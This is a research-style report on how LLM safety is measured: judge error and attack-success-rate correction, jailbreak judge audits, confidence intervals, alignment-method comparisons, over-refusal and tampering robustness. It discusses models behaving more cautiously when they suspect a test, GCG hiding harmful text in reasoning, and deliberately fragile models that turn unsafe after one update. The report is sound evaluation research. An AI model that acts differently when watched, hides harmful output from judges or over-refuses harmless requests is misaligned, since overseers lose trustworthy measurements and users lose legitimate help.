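Suppose that a share a of a model's responses is truly harmful. The judge catches some of these, and the share it catches is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the harmless responses, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). The flagged responses are the harmful ones it caught plus the harmless ones it got wrong, so on average:

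expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally safe, with a = 0.5, and a judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The following error rates produce those figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
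| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because the two kinds of mistake add up to 20% for each model.

Errors like these have affected published results. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study reporting that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. When the same study scored one attack with a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look safer instead of Haiku.

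Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In practice, testers have to estimate both error rates by having people label a sample of responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

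The correction can make a comparison less accurate if testers use the same error rates for every model. In the example, using the average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23 for both models gives corrected values of 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates assumes the judge behaves the same with each model. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, since the correction divides by their difference. A 3-point error in the ASR becomes a 5-point error in the result when the difference is 0.6, and a 30-point error when it is 0.1.

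The error rates for the MLCommons benchmark's judge came from a different mix of responses than the benchmark itself, and correcting the results with them gives an impossible answer. Compared with human labels on 859 responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. The benchmark's overall rate of harmful responses under attack was 18.65%, so the formula gives (0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379), or about −42%. A judge that flagged 37.9% of harmless responses would have reported at least that much harm even for a perfectly safe model. The error rates from the labelled sample therefore cannot apply to the whole benchmark, perhaps because it contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues caution against treating their absolute rates as precise. They still defend the relative grades because part of the error is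 common to all the models, though they acknowledge that it may vary between them.

### What audits of judges have found

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges' verdicts on the same 596 responses with the majority vote of three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models given short grading instructions. The people considered about 45% of the responses harmful. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that the people also considered harmful, and the last column is calculated from the other two columns and the 45% rate.

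| Judge | Precision | Harmful responses caught (TPR) | ASR this judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | about 3% |

So the same responses could have produced a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and better wording might have helped the general-purpose models. He recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which works well for the classifier (53% becomes 44%) but not for Qwen2.5-7B, whose figure stays at 8%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, so this correction cannot account for harmful responses the judge missed.

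*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more encouraging results for six established judging methods. Five of them ran on the same underlying language model, so that differences between them would reflect the method. On 400 labelled responses, JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier's agreement was 88.3%. On a second set of 330 responses, none of which were refusals, JADES agreed with people 95.2% of the time. A method from JailbreakBench agreed 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless. Each set came from a paper that had introduced one of the six methods, in one case JADES, which may have helped those methods.

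*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest of these audits, with 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, four judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. On responses to unmodified questions, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for one of Google's Gemma models.

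The same classifier scored about 90% in Gao's audit. The scores probably differ mainly because of how the researchers chose the responses. To save effort, *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. People agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of them, or 22%. The sample therefore left out easy refusals and contained mostly harmless responses that one judge had already misclassified, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. The result shows that judges are unreliable on the borderline responses that attacks often produce, but it doesn't show that they are no better than guessing across all responses.

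These borderline responses matter most when testers make many attempts and count any success, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated attempts, two judges marked 4.4% and 0.3% of the same responses as unsafe. On the 20 hardest questions, almost all of the stricter judge's flags were false alarms, which made up about 1.4% of responses. If false alarms at that rate were independent, a model that never gave a harmful response would still reach an ASR of 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%, after 100 attempts.

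In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction for precision and the lowest afterwards. This casts some doubt on Best-of-N's late lead over TAP in the equal-budget study, which relied on a single automated judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each question instead of stopping at the first.

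### Willingness and the quality of the answer

Yes-or-no scoring counts a vague, useless answer the same as a detailed, dangerous one. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, distinguishes them. As Mu describes it, the judge first decides whether the model refused, and a refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other response on how specific and convincing it is, and the method converts these ratings into a single score between 0 and 1.

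Suppose that model A answers 40% of harmful questions, but so vaguely that each answer scores 0.1, while model B answers only 10%, with answers that score 0.9. Model A has the higher ASR, but its average score over all the questions is 0.04, compared with 0.09 for model B. He et al. found a similar discrepancy in practice. One attack had an ASR of 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the average StrongREJECT score was 0.014 for Gemini and 0.086 for Claude.

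The average score is not necessarily the better measure of alignment, because the quality of harmful help also depends on what a model knows. A weak model with poor alignment can score low because its answers are bad. Comparisons of alignment methods are more informative when they report the share of questions answered and the average quality of those answers separately. A convincing answer may also be wrong, and checking that takes an expert.

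The MLCommons benchmark instead has its judge give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much it would help someone carry out the act. The scores can differ because a model may condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. When nine people rated 40 responses, they agreed less on acceptability (0.54) and practical help (0.63) than on the final verdict (0.88).

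### Could the difference be chance?

An attack success rate is somewhat uncertain even with a perfect judge and a good set of questions, because the questions are only a sample. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

If testers ask two models separate sets of n questions each and find rates pA and pB, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

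(pA − pB) ± 1.96 × √[pA(1 − pA)/n + pB(1 − pB)/n]

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against attacks, uses the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 95% intervals, along with a standard test for two proportions. For the models from the start of this report, with 30 and 12 harmful responses to 200 questions, the difference is 9 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 questions and the same rates, the interval would run from about −3 to 21, and the testers could not rule out that the models were equally safe. For the two retrained chatbots that gave 655 and 646 harmful answers to 700 questions in 2023, the interval runs from about −1.4 to 4.0 points.

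When both models answer the same questions, testers can estimate the difference more precisely by looking at the questions on which the models differ. Suppose both models gave harmful responses to 10 of the 200 questions, only A did on another 20, and only B did on another 2. The difference is still 9 points, but the interval for paired results is narrower, from about 4.6 to 13.4, because questions that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

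These simple formulas work poorly when rates are close to zero, as they often are for well-defended models. Timm and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which still give sensible results there. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a broadly successful attack, the Wilson interval for the true share of combinations that are still extends up to about 0.4%.

Judge error adds to the uncertainty. If people check 100 harmless responses and the judge wrongly flags 16, its true FPR could easily be 7 points higher or lower. In the earlier example with model A, that alone would move the corrected rate by about 6 points in either direction. An interval based on questions also describes only two particular models, and a second training run with the same alignment method might produce a model with a different ASR. To compare methods, researchers would ideally train several models with each.

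### Models that suspect a test

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the request looks like a test. If these models then behave more cautiously than they would with ordinary users, the measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (August 2026), researchers removed mentions of a safety test from models' reasoning and let the models continue from that point. The models refused 76.3% of the time when they brought up testing again and 67.2% when they did not. In a more closely matched comparison, leaving the original mention in place raised refusals by 3.94 points. The researchers warn that the groups may differ in other ways, so neither comparison cleanly measures cause and effect.

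Experiments that change a model's internal representation of being tested provide stronger evidence of a causal link. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) reports that such changes affect whether models comply with harmful requests. If one alignment method makes models more likely to notice tests, it may win a close comparison for that reason, even if the effect is only a few points. An effect of that size would matter little if it were the same for every model. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down.

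### What a fair comparison must report

The AI Security Leaderboard is an example of good practice. Timm and colleagues had outside experts review half of their harmful goals and compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Because they also published error rates for each field, readers can see that the judge missed 33% of the harmful responses in biology, which a single overall rate would have hidden. An attack that always worked in biology might therefore score only about 67%, below the 75% that the leaderboard requires.

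At a minimum, readers of a comparison between alignment methods need to know:

- which models the testers used, whether they share a base model, and what settings, system instructions and outside filters were in place;
- what counted as a harmful response, in enough detail for someone else to apply the definition;
- where the questions came from, who checked that answering them would be harmful, and the results for each category;
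- which attacks the testers used, which models they developed them on, and how many attempts they allowed;
- the ASR at several budgets, including one attempt with no attack;
- the judge's TPR and FPR for each model and attack, measured against human labels on similar responses;
- a confidence interval for the difference between the models;
- each model's utility, and how often it refuses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

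Testers should also keep every response and verdict, and share them with other researchers where it is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records lacked the detail needed to recalculate the published rates on a common basis.

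## What have prompt-based tests shown about different alignment methods?

A controlled comparison of two alignment methods must use the same base model and the same tests, and change only the alignment step. Comparisons between products from different companies almost never meet these conditions, and even comparisons between two products from one company can mislead.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two forms of safety training. Refusal training teaches a model either to comply or to decline, depending on what the user seems to want. Safe-completion training rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer the safety rules allow. That answer may be general information without the dangerous details.

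OpenAI researchers trained two models that were meant to differ only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The two models were about equally safe on prompts with malicious intent. The researchers also compared two products, and found that GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was 10 percentage points safer on malicious prompts than o3, which had refusal training. The result from the controlled pair suggests that most of this gain came from other differences between the products, such as training data or general ability, so comparing only the products could overstate the effect of safe-completion training.

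In the controlled pair, however, the safe-completion model was safer on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Human reviewers judged it more helpful than the refusal-trained model 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

Small differences in the base model can also affect the result. *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a 2026 study, compared two versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pre-training, which used ordinary web text for the first and safety-related text for the second. After the same SFT, both went through the same reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The first version's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 18.2 points and the second's by 10.5. Settings within one method matter too. According to *QA-LIGN* (2025), DPO with smaller batches may produce a safer model that is much less helpful with harmless prompts.

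### Four kinds of chatbot and 38,961 attacks

The first large comparison was Anthropic's red-teaming study of 2022. Ganguli and colleagues tested four kinds of chatbot, each at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights):

- The plain model saw one example conversation, which showed it how to act as an assistant.
- The prompted model saw 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
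- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time. A preference model, trained to predict which replies people find less harmful, scored them, and the tester saw only the best two.
- The RLHF model had learned through reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the same preference model.

The researchers randomly assigned 324 crowdworkers to attack different kinds of chatbots, without telling them which kind they had. By the testers' own ratings, the plain and prompted models were about equally easy to attack, the models with rejection sampling were the hardest, and size made no clear difference for any kind. By the preference model's scores, however, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion weights they were as hard to attack as the models with rejection sampling.

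A weakness of the RLHF result is that the model used to score the replies was the same one the RLHF chatbots had been trained to score well on. If larger chatbots are better at earning high scores, their scores will improve with size whether or not people find the replies less harmful. The testers' ratings did not confirm the trend, but those ratings were noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

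Rejection sampling looked safest, but Ganguli and colleagues observed that its replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive. An evasive reply counts as a failed attack even if it would also have been unhelpful to a user with an innocent question.

The study also showed that red-teaming results depend heavily on the attackers. The 14 example conversations had made models less toxic in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, but they gave no clear protection against people who could adapt their attacks. The crowdworkers also missed some weaknesses. In informal tests, the researchers got the RLHF model to produce offensive replies by asking it to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the published attacks.

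### Better on one harm, worse on another

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five kinds of behaviour separately, whereas Ganguli and colleagues asked one broad question about harm. They fine-tuned four base models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on the preferred answers from about 100,000 pairs in a public Anthropic dataset. From each SFT model they then trained one version with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. The PPO and DPO versions therefore had the same starting point and closely matched data.

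| Behaviour | Test | Result after PPO or DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Share missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to draw toxic text | No clear change |
| Bias | Say whether 1,152 stereotyped statements are right | Share agreed with rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% on average |
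| Privacy | Keep a secret that the user has just shared | Leaks rose by 12% on average |

PPO and DPO moved each of the four clear results in the same direction, so the choice between them mattered less than what they had in common. SFT, which came before preference training, caused most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness. PPO and DPO caused most of the increase in privacy leaks. The privacy test measured whether a model would repeat something from the current conversation, not whether it would leak private text from its training data.

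Li and colleagues suggest that the bias increased because training for helpfulness makes models more inclined to agree with users. The same tendency could explain some of the improvement in ethics. In the ethics test, models were asked whether each of 983 actions was against human morality. All the actions were wrong, so a model that always said yes would have had a perfect score, while the same habit would have produced the worst possible score on the bias test. The dataset was general-purpose, so the study does not show that preference training aimed specifically at bias would make bias worse.

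To find out which training examples were responsible, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the model's loss on a test example, a measure of how badly it predicts that example, would change if a training example counted for slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of test loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training loss)

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. If the gradients for a training example and a test response point in similar directions, learning from the example also makes the response more likely. H is the Hessian, a table of how the loss curves as each pair of weights changes. It corrects for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Nobody can invert this table exactly for billions of weights, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf. For PPO, they applied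 it to the reward model instead of the chatbot.

Each test example paired the model's responses from before and after a training stage. The researchers scaled each training example's score to between −1 and 1, and a positive score meant that the example had pushed the model towards the observed change. The average scores for the two largest models ranged from about −0.02 to 0.12. An average near zero can mean that a few examples accounted for most of the change. When the researchers picked out training examples that looked harmful to a human reader, the scores mostly matched their expectations.

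Li and colleagues treat the mostly positive averages as support for their method, but the support is weak. The calculation estimated how the training data had contributed to a change that training on that data had just produced, so positive scores were likely from the start. A stronger test would be to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the bias falls. Li and colleagues chose influence functions to avoid the computation that such retraining requires.

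### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. The most common test for it is XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses everything would have the lowest possible attack success rate (ASR), but its over-refusal rate would be 100%.

Over-refusal arises because harmful and harmless requests share vocabulary. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how a model can learn to associate refusal with words in the harmful training examples, and then refuse innocent requests that contain them. Reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with a safety reward on harmful prompts alone. Refusing always earned the reward, so the model learned to refuse with little reasoning. For example, it declined to explain how to shoot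 a goal in football.

Over-refusal can rise with almost no change in scores on exam-style benchmarks. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, applied DPO to three models that already followed instructions. On average, DPO reduced the ASR of one role-play attack from 41.1% to 2.7%. The score on the MMLU exam fell only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.3%, but over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%.

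DPO does not always increase over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports on a model trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with the study by Guan and colleagues. The Hausa model already refused far too much, so DPO had over-refusal to correct, whereas the models in their study were still easy to attack.

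### Refusing outright or reasoning first

Many researchers have recently compared training a model to refuse directly with training it to reason about safety before it answers. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a version of the second approach in which the model learns to reason over written safety rules.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, fine-tuned two models on the same 500 harmful requests and changed only the answers. One version of each model learned to give a one-line refusal, another to reason over detailed rules, and a third to reason from a simple rule and some example cases. Before this training, an attack that disguises requests with persuasive language succeeded 48.7% of the time against Deepthought-8B. Training lowered that rate to 6.1% with one-line refusals, 31.1% with the simple rule and cases, and 39.7% with detailed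 rules.

Plain refusal had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in five of the six combinations of model and attack. The exception was Llama-3-8B under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. There, reasoning from cases had an ASR of 30.5%, against 37.1% for plain refusal. But plain refusal reduced helpfulness on XSTest's harmless questions more than either kind of reasoning did. All 500 training requests were harmful, so the plain-refusal model was trained only to refuse.

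Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, included harmless requests in the training data, and in their tests reasoning did better. They trained three base models on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, using either ordinary SFT or SFT on answers that included reasoning about safety. They also tried odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The tests used 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, covering plain requests and six attacks. Lower is better in every column of the table.

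| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
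| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary SFT had the highest over-refusal rate on all three models, and it was usually the easiest to attack as well. A model can therefore refuse harmless questions and still answer disguised harmful ones, so over-refusal is not simply a side effect of making a model safer.

The choice between ORPO and reasoning is less clear. On Llama, ORPO did better on all three tests. On Gemma, ORPO was much harder to attack but refused 31.6% of the harmless questions, compared with 0.8% for reasoning. A developer who cared mostly about misuse might prefer ORPO for Gemma, while one building a general assistant might not. Over-refusals were counted by searching for typical refusal phrases, which could miss refusals with unusual wording.

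ORPO's lead may also come partly from its training data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts. Other results make its advantage look less general. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), an ORPO model's safety score fell from 0.94 on familiar kinds of prompt to 0.73 on one unfamiliar set, while a DPO model's score fell only from 0.98 to 0.91.

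Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in four ways, using the same prompts and equal computing power: SFT with reasoning, DPO with reasoning, reinforcement learning without reasoning, and reinforcement learning with reasoning, which they named TARS. They trained each kind on five mixtures, from 10% to 90% harmful prompts, to compare whole curves of safety against over-refusal instead of single points.

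The tests of TARS measured safety with HarmBench, a benchmark released in 2024 by a group led by Mantas Mazeika. HarmBench provides 400 harmful behaviours and a classifier to judge responses, which made it easier to compare results across many attacks. Averaged over four attacks, TARS had the best balance of safety and willingness to answer harmless questions. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, so reasoning alone did not account for the result.

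That order depended on the attack. Reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning under PAIR, but less safe under GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for a string of text to add to the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that GCG sometimes made a reasoning model write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, followed by a safe final answer. The judge read only the final answer whenever the model had marked the end of its reasoning, so these responses counted as safe, even though users would see the harmful text in a product that shows the reasoning.

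### How the ranking changes

The table shows three pairs of methods whose ranking reverses when the test changes. Lower figures are better. The last two rows come from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and are for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. SafeChain trains a model on long safety reasoning copied from a stronger model (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt.

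| What changes | Methods | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | No alignment v. SFT and DPO | Wrong actions missed: 56.8% v. 40.3% | Agreement with stereotypes: under 0.4 v. over 0.8 |
| Attack | Plain refusal v. GRPO | StrongREJECT questions: 0.6% v. 7.7% | WildJailbreak's disguised requests: 32.6% v. 12.4% |
| Cost in utility | Plain refusal v. SafeChain | StrongREJECT questions: 0.6% v. 46.3% | Over-refusal on XSTest: 50.0% v. 1.6% |

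The base model can change the result just as much. GRPO reduced the rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT questions from 54.0% to 7.7% on the DeepSeek model but increased it from 8.3% to 32.0% on Qwen3-4B.

Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation for GRPO's failures. It scores each answer relative to the average of its group, so if all the answers to a prompt are equally unsafe, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing about safety from them. If a model has a probability p of answering safely, the chance that a group of G independent answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is:

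1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model generates eight answers to a prompt and each has a 5% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is safe is about 34%. Training therefore does not improve the model's safety in about two thirds of its attempts at the prompts where it most needs to improve.

Over-refusal rates for the same method can differ widely between studies. Chen and colleagues report rates on XSTest of 0.0% for SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder, and 2.4% for STAR-1, which uses a small, carefully filtered set of safety examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports 41.2% and 36.4% for the same two methods on what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter model. The two studies report similar rates for the model without either method, 1.2% and 1.6%, so the gap probably comes from how each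 study obtained or ran the safety-trained versions. Comparing one method's score from the first study with the other's from the second could therefore be misleading.

Recipes such as SafeChain and STAR-1 come with their own training data, so comparing them partly means comparing datasets. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which introduced a method that trains a model on its own safety reasoning, addressed this by retraining SafePath on the same prompts as its own method. SafePath's average rate of harmful responses was then 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for the ThinkSafe method.

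New alignment methods usually perform best in the papers that introduce them, as ThinkSafe did. TARS had the best balance in the study by Kim and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues found the best average safety for their own method, Beacon. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained with the new reasoning method answered 96.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 64.0% for one trained with DPO. These results may all be accurate, but researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. The comparisons by Li, Guan, Nguyen and their respective colleagues deserve extra weight because none of them had a new alignment method to promote.

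## How do alignment methods compare when testers may retrain the model?

Prompt-based tests leave out something that matters whenever a model's weights may change: how much change it takes to undo the safety training. Two chatbots that refuse every harmful request in a prompt-based test both have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. One of them might stop refusing after ten steps of retraining and the other only after ten thousand. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

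The 2023 Unalignment study broke the safeguards of every model it retrained, so it could not rank the models. Later studies have tested many more safeguards and different kinds of retraining, and the most informative ones recorded how much retraining each safeguard withstood.

### Models that no prompt can tell apart

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that testers cannot answer this question by prompting, even with unlimited prompts. They start with a set of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer that the model should never give to it. They call a model statically aligned if it gives none of these answers, and robustly aligned for a particular training set if it also gives none after one gradient step of any size on that set.

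Under mild technical conditions, the theorem shows that static alignment does not guarantee robust alignment, and that no black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify robust alignment. This holds for any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty training set, even a harmless one unrelated to the forbidden answers.

The reason is that different weights can compute exactly the same function. The simplest case has two weights:

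f(x) = w2 × w1 × x

Multiplying w1 by some number k and dividing w2 by k leaves every output unchanged. But it does affect learning, because a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other one. To a first approximation, the change in the output after one step is proportional to:

k² × w1² + w2² ÷ k²

If both weights are 1, this comes to 2 for k = 1 and about 100 for k = 10, so the same training example changes the second model's output about 50 times as much. Suppose the example lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. Before this update, the two models give the same output for every input. In the first model, both weights fall from 1 to 0.99, and the output for x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.98. In the second, the weights fall from 10 and 0.1 to 9.999 and 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

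The full proof replaces k with a matrix. In a network with enough spare weights, someone can choose the matrix so that the update produces a particular forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

These theorems prove only that such models can exist. Bakman and colleagues say they do not claim that ordinary training often produces them. To see whether the effect was possible in real language models, they trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well with their current weights and badly after a single update on 32 ordinary instruction examples. They gave the original models the same update as a control. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

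| Measure | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to AdvBench's harmful requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Safe responses to HarmfulQA's harmful questions | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 42.7% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Leakage of facts it should have forgotten (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

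Trivia scores dropped because the researchers had deliberately trained the fragile model to answer dishonestly after the update. The model remained largely as capable as before on general tests of utility.

The damage depended on the data used in the update. Other examples from the same instruction collection had almost the same effect, but the fragile Llama model still gave safe responses to 92.3% of the AdvBench requests after one step on mathematics problems. A tester who tried only that step would also have missed the problem. Weight-based tests therefore need several kinds of retraining data, just as prompt-based tests need a range of attacks.

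The fragile language models also differ from those in the proof because their outputs did not exactly match the originals' before the update. A thorough enough set of prompts might in principle have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model could train it to pass any known benchmark.

### Nine kinds of tampering

The broadest comparison so far comes from Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or its internal activity. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some were base models, some had been through post-training, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The nine kinds of tampering were:

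- retraining on harmless text, either by changing all the weights or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights;
- retraining on harmful examples, again in both ways;
- retraining on harmful examples translated into French;
- three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with a prompt-based attack;
- an attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

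The effect of retraining depends on settings such as the number of steps and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations for each pairing of model and attack, except that the attack on internal representations took too many resources to repeat, so they ran it with fixed settings. They used StrongREJECT to score each response for harm from 0 to 1. Of the 40 resulting models, they kept the most harmful one that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

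Without this limit on lost utility, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but is no longer much use. When the researchers retrained all the weights of Qwen3-8B and selected only for the highest harm score, its exam score fell from 59% to 18%. The judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a model may score highly for confident nonsense. An attacker who wanted real help would have gained little from the retrained model, and counting the attack as a success would exaggerate how weak the original model's safeguards are.

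For each model, the researchers reported the worst score under any attack and the average score under the malicious attacks. The worst score is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The average gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to search for one. All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored almost the same, with worst scores of 0.86 to 0.90 and averages of 0.82 to 0.85.

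Post-training appeared to help in one model family and hurt in another. The table shows average scores under malicious attacks, as rated by the study's second judge, a small model trained for the task. Its scores were lower than the main judge's but followed the same pattern.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
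| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The separate parts of the main judge's score show that, after tampering, the base and post-trained versions of the 8B Llama model refused equally often, about 10% of the time, but the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. This suggests that post-training had taught the model to answer questions well and that tampering did not remove that skill. The results therefore don't necessarily show that Qwen's developers found a more durable alignment method than Meta's.

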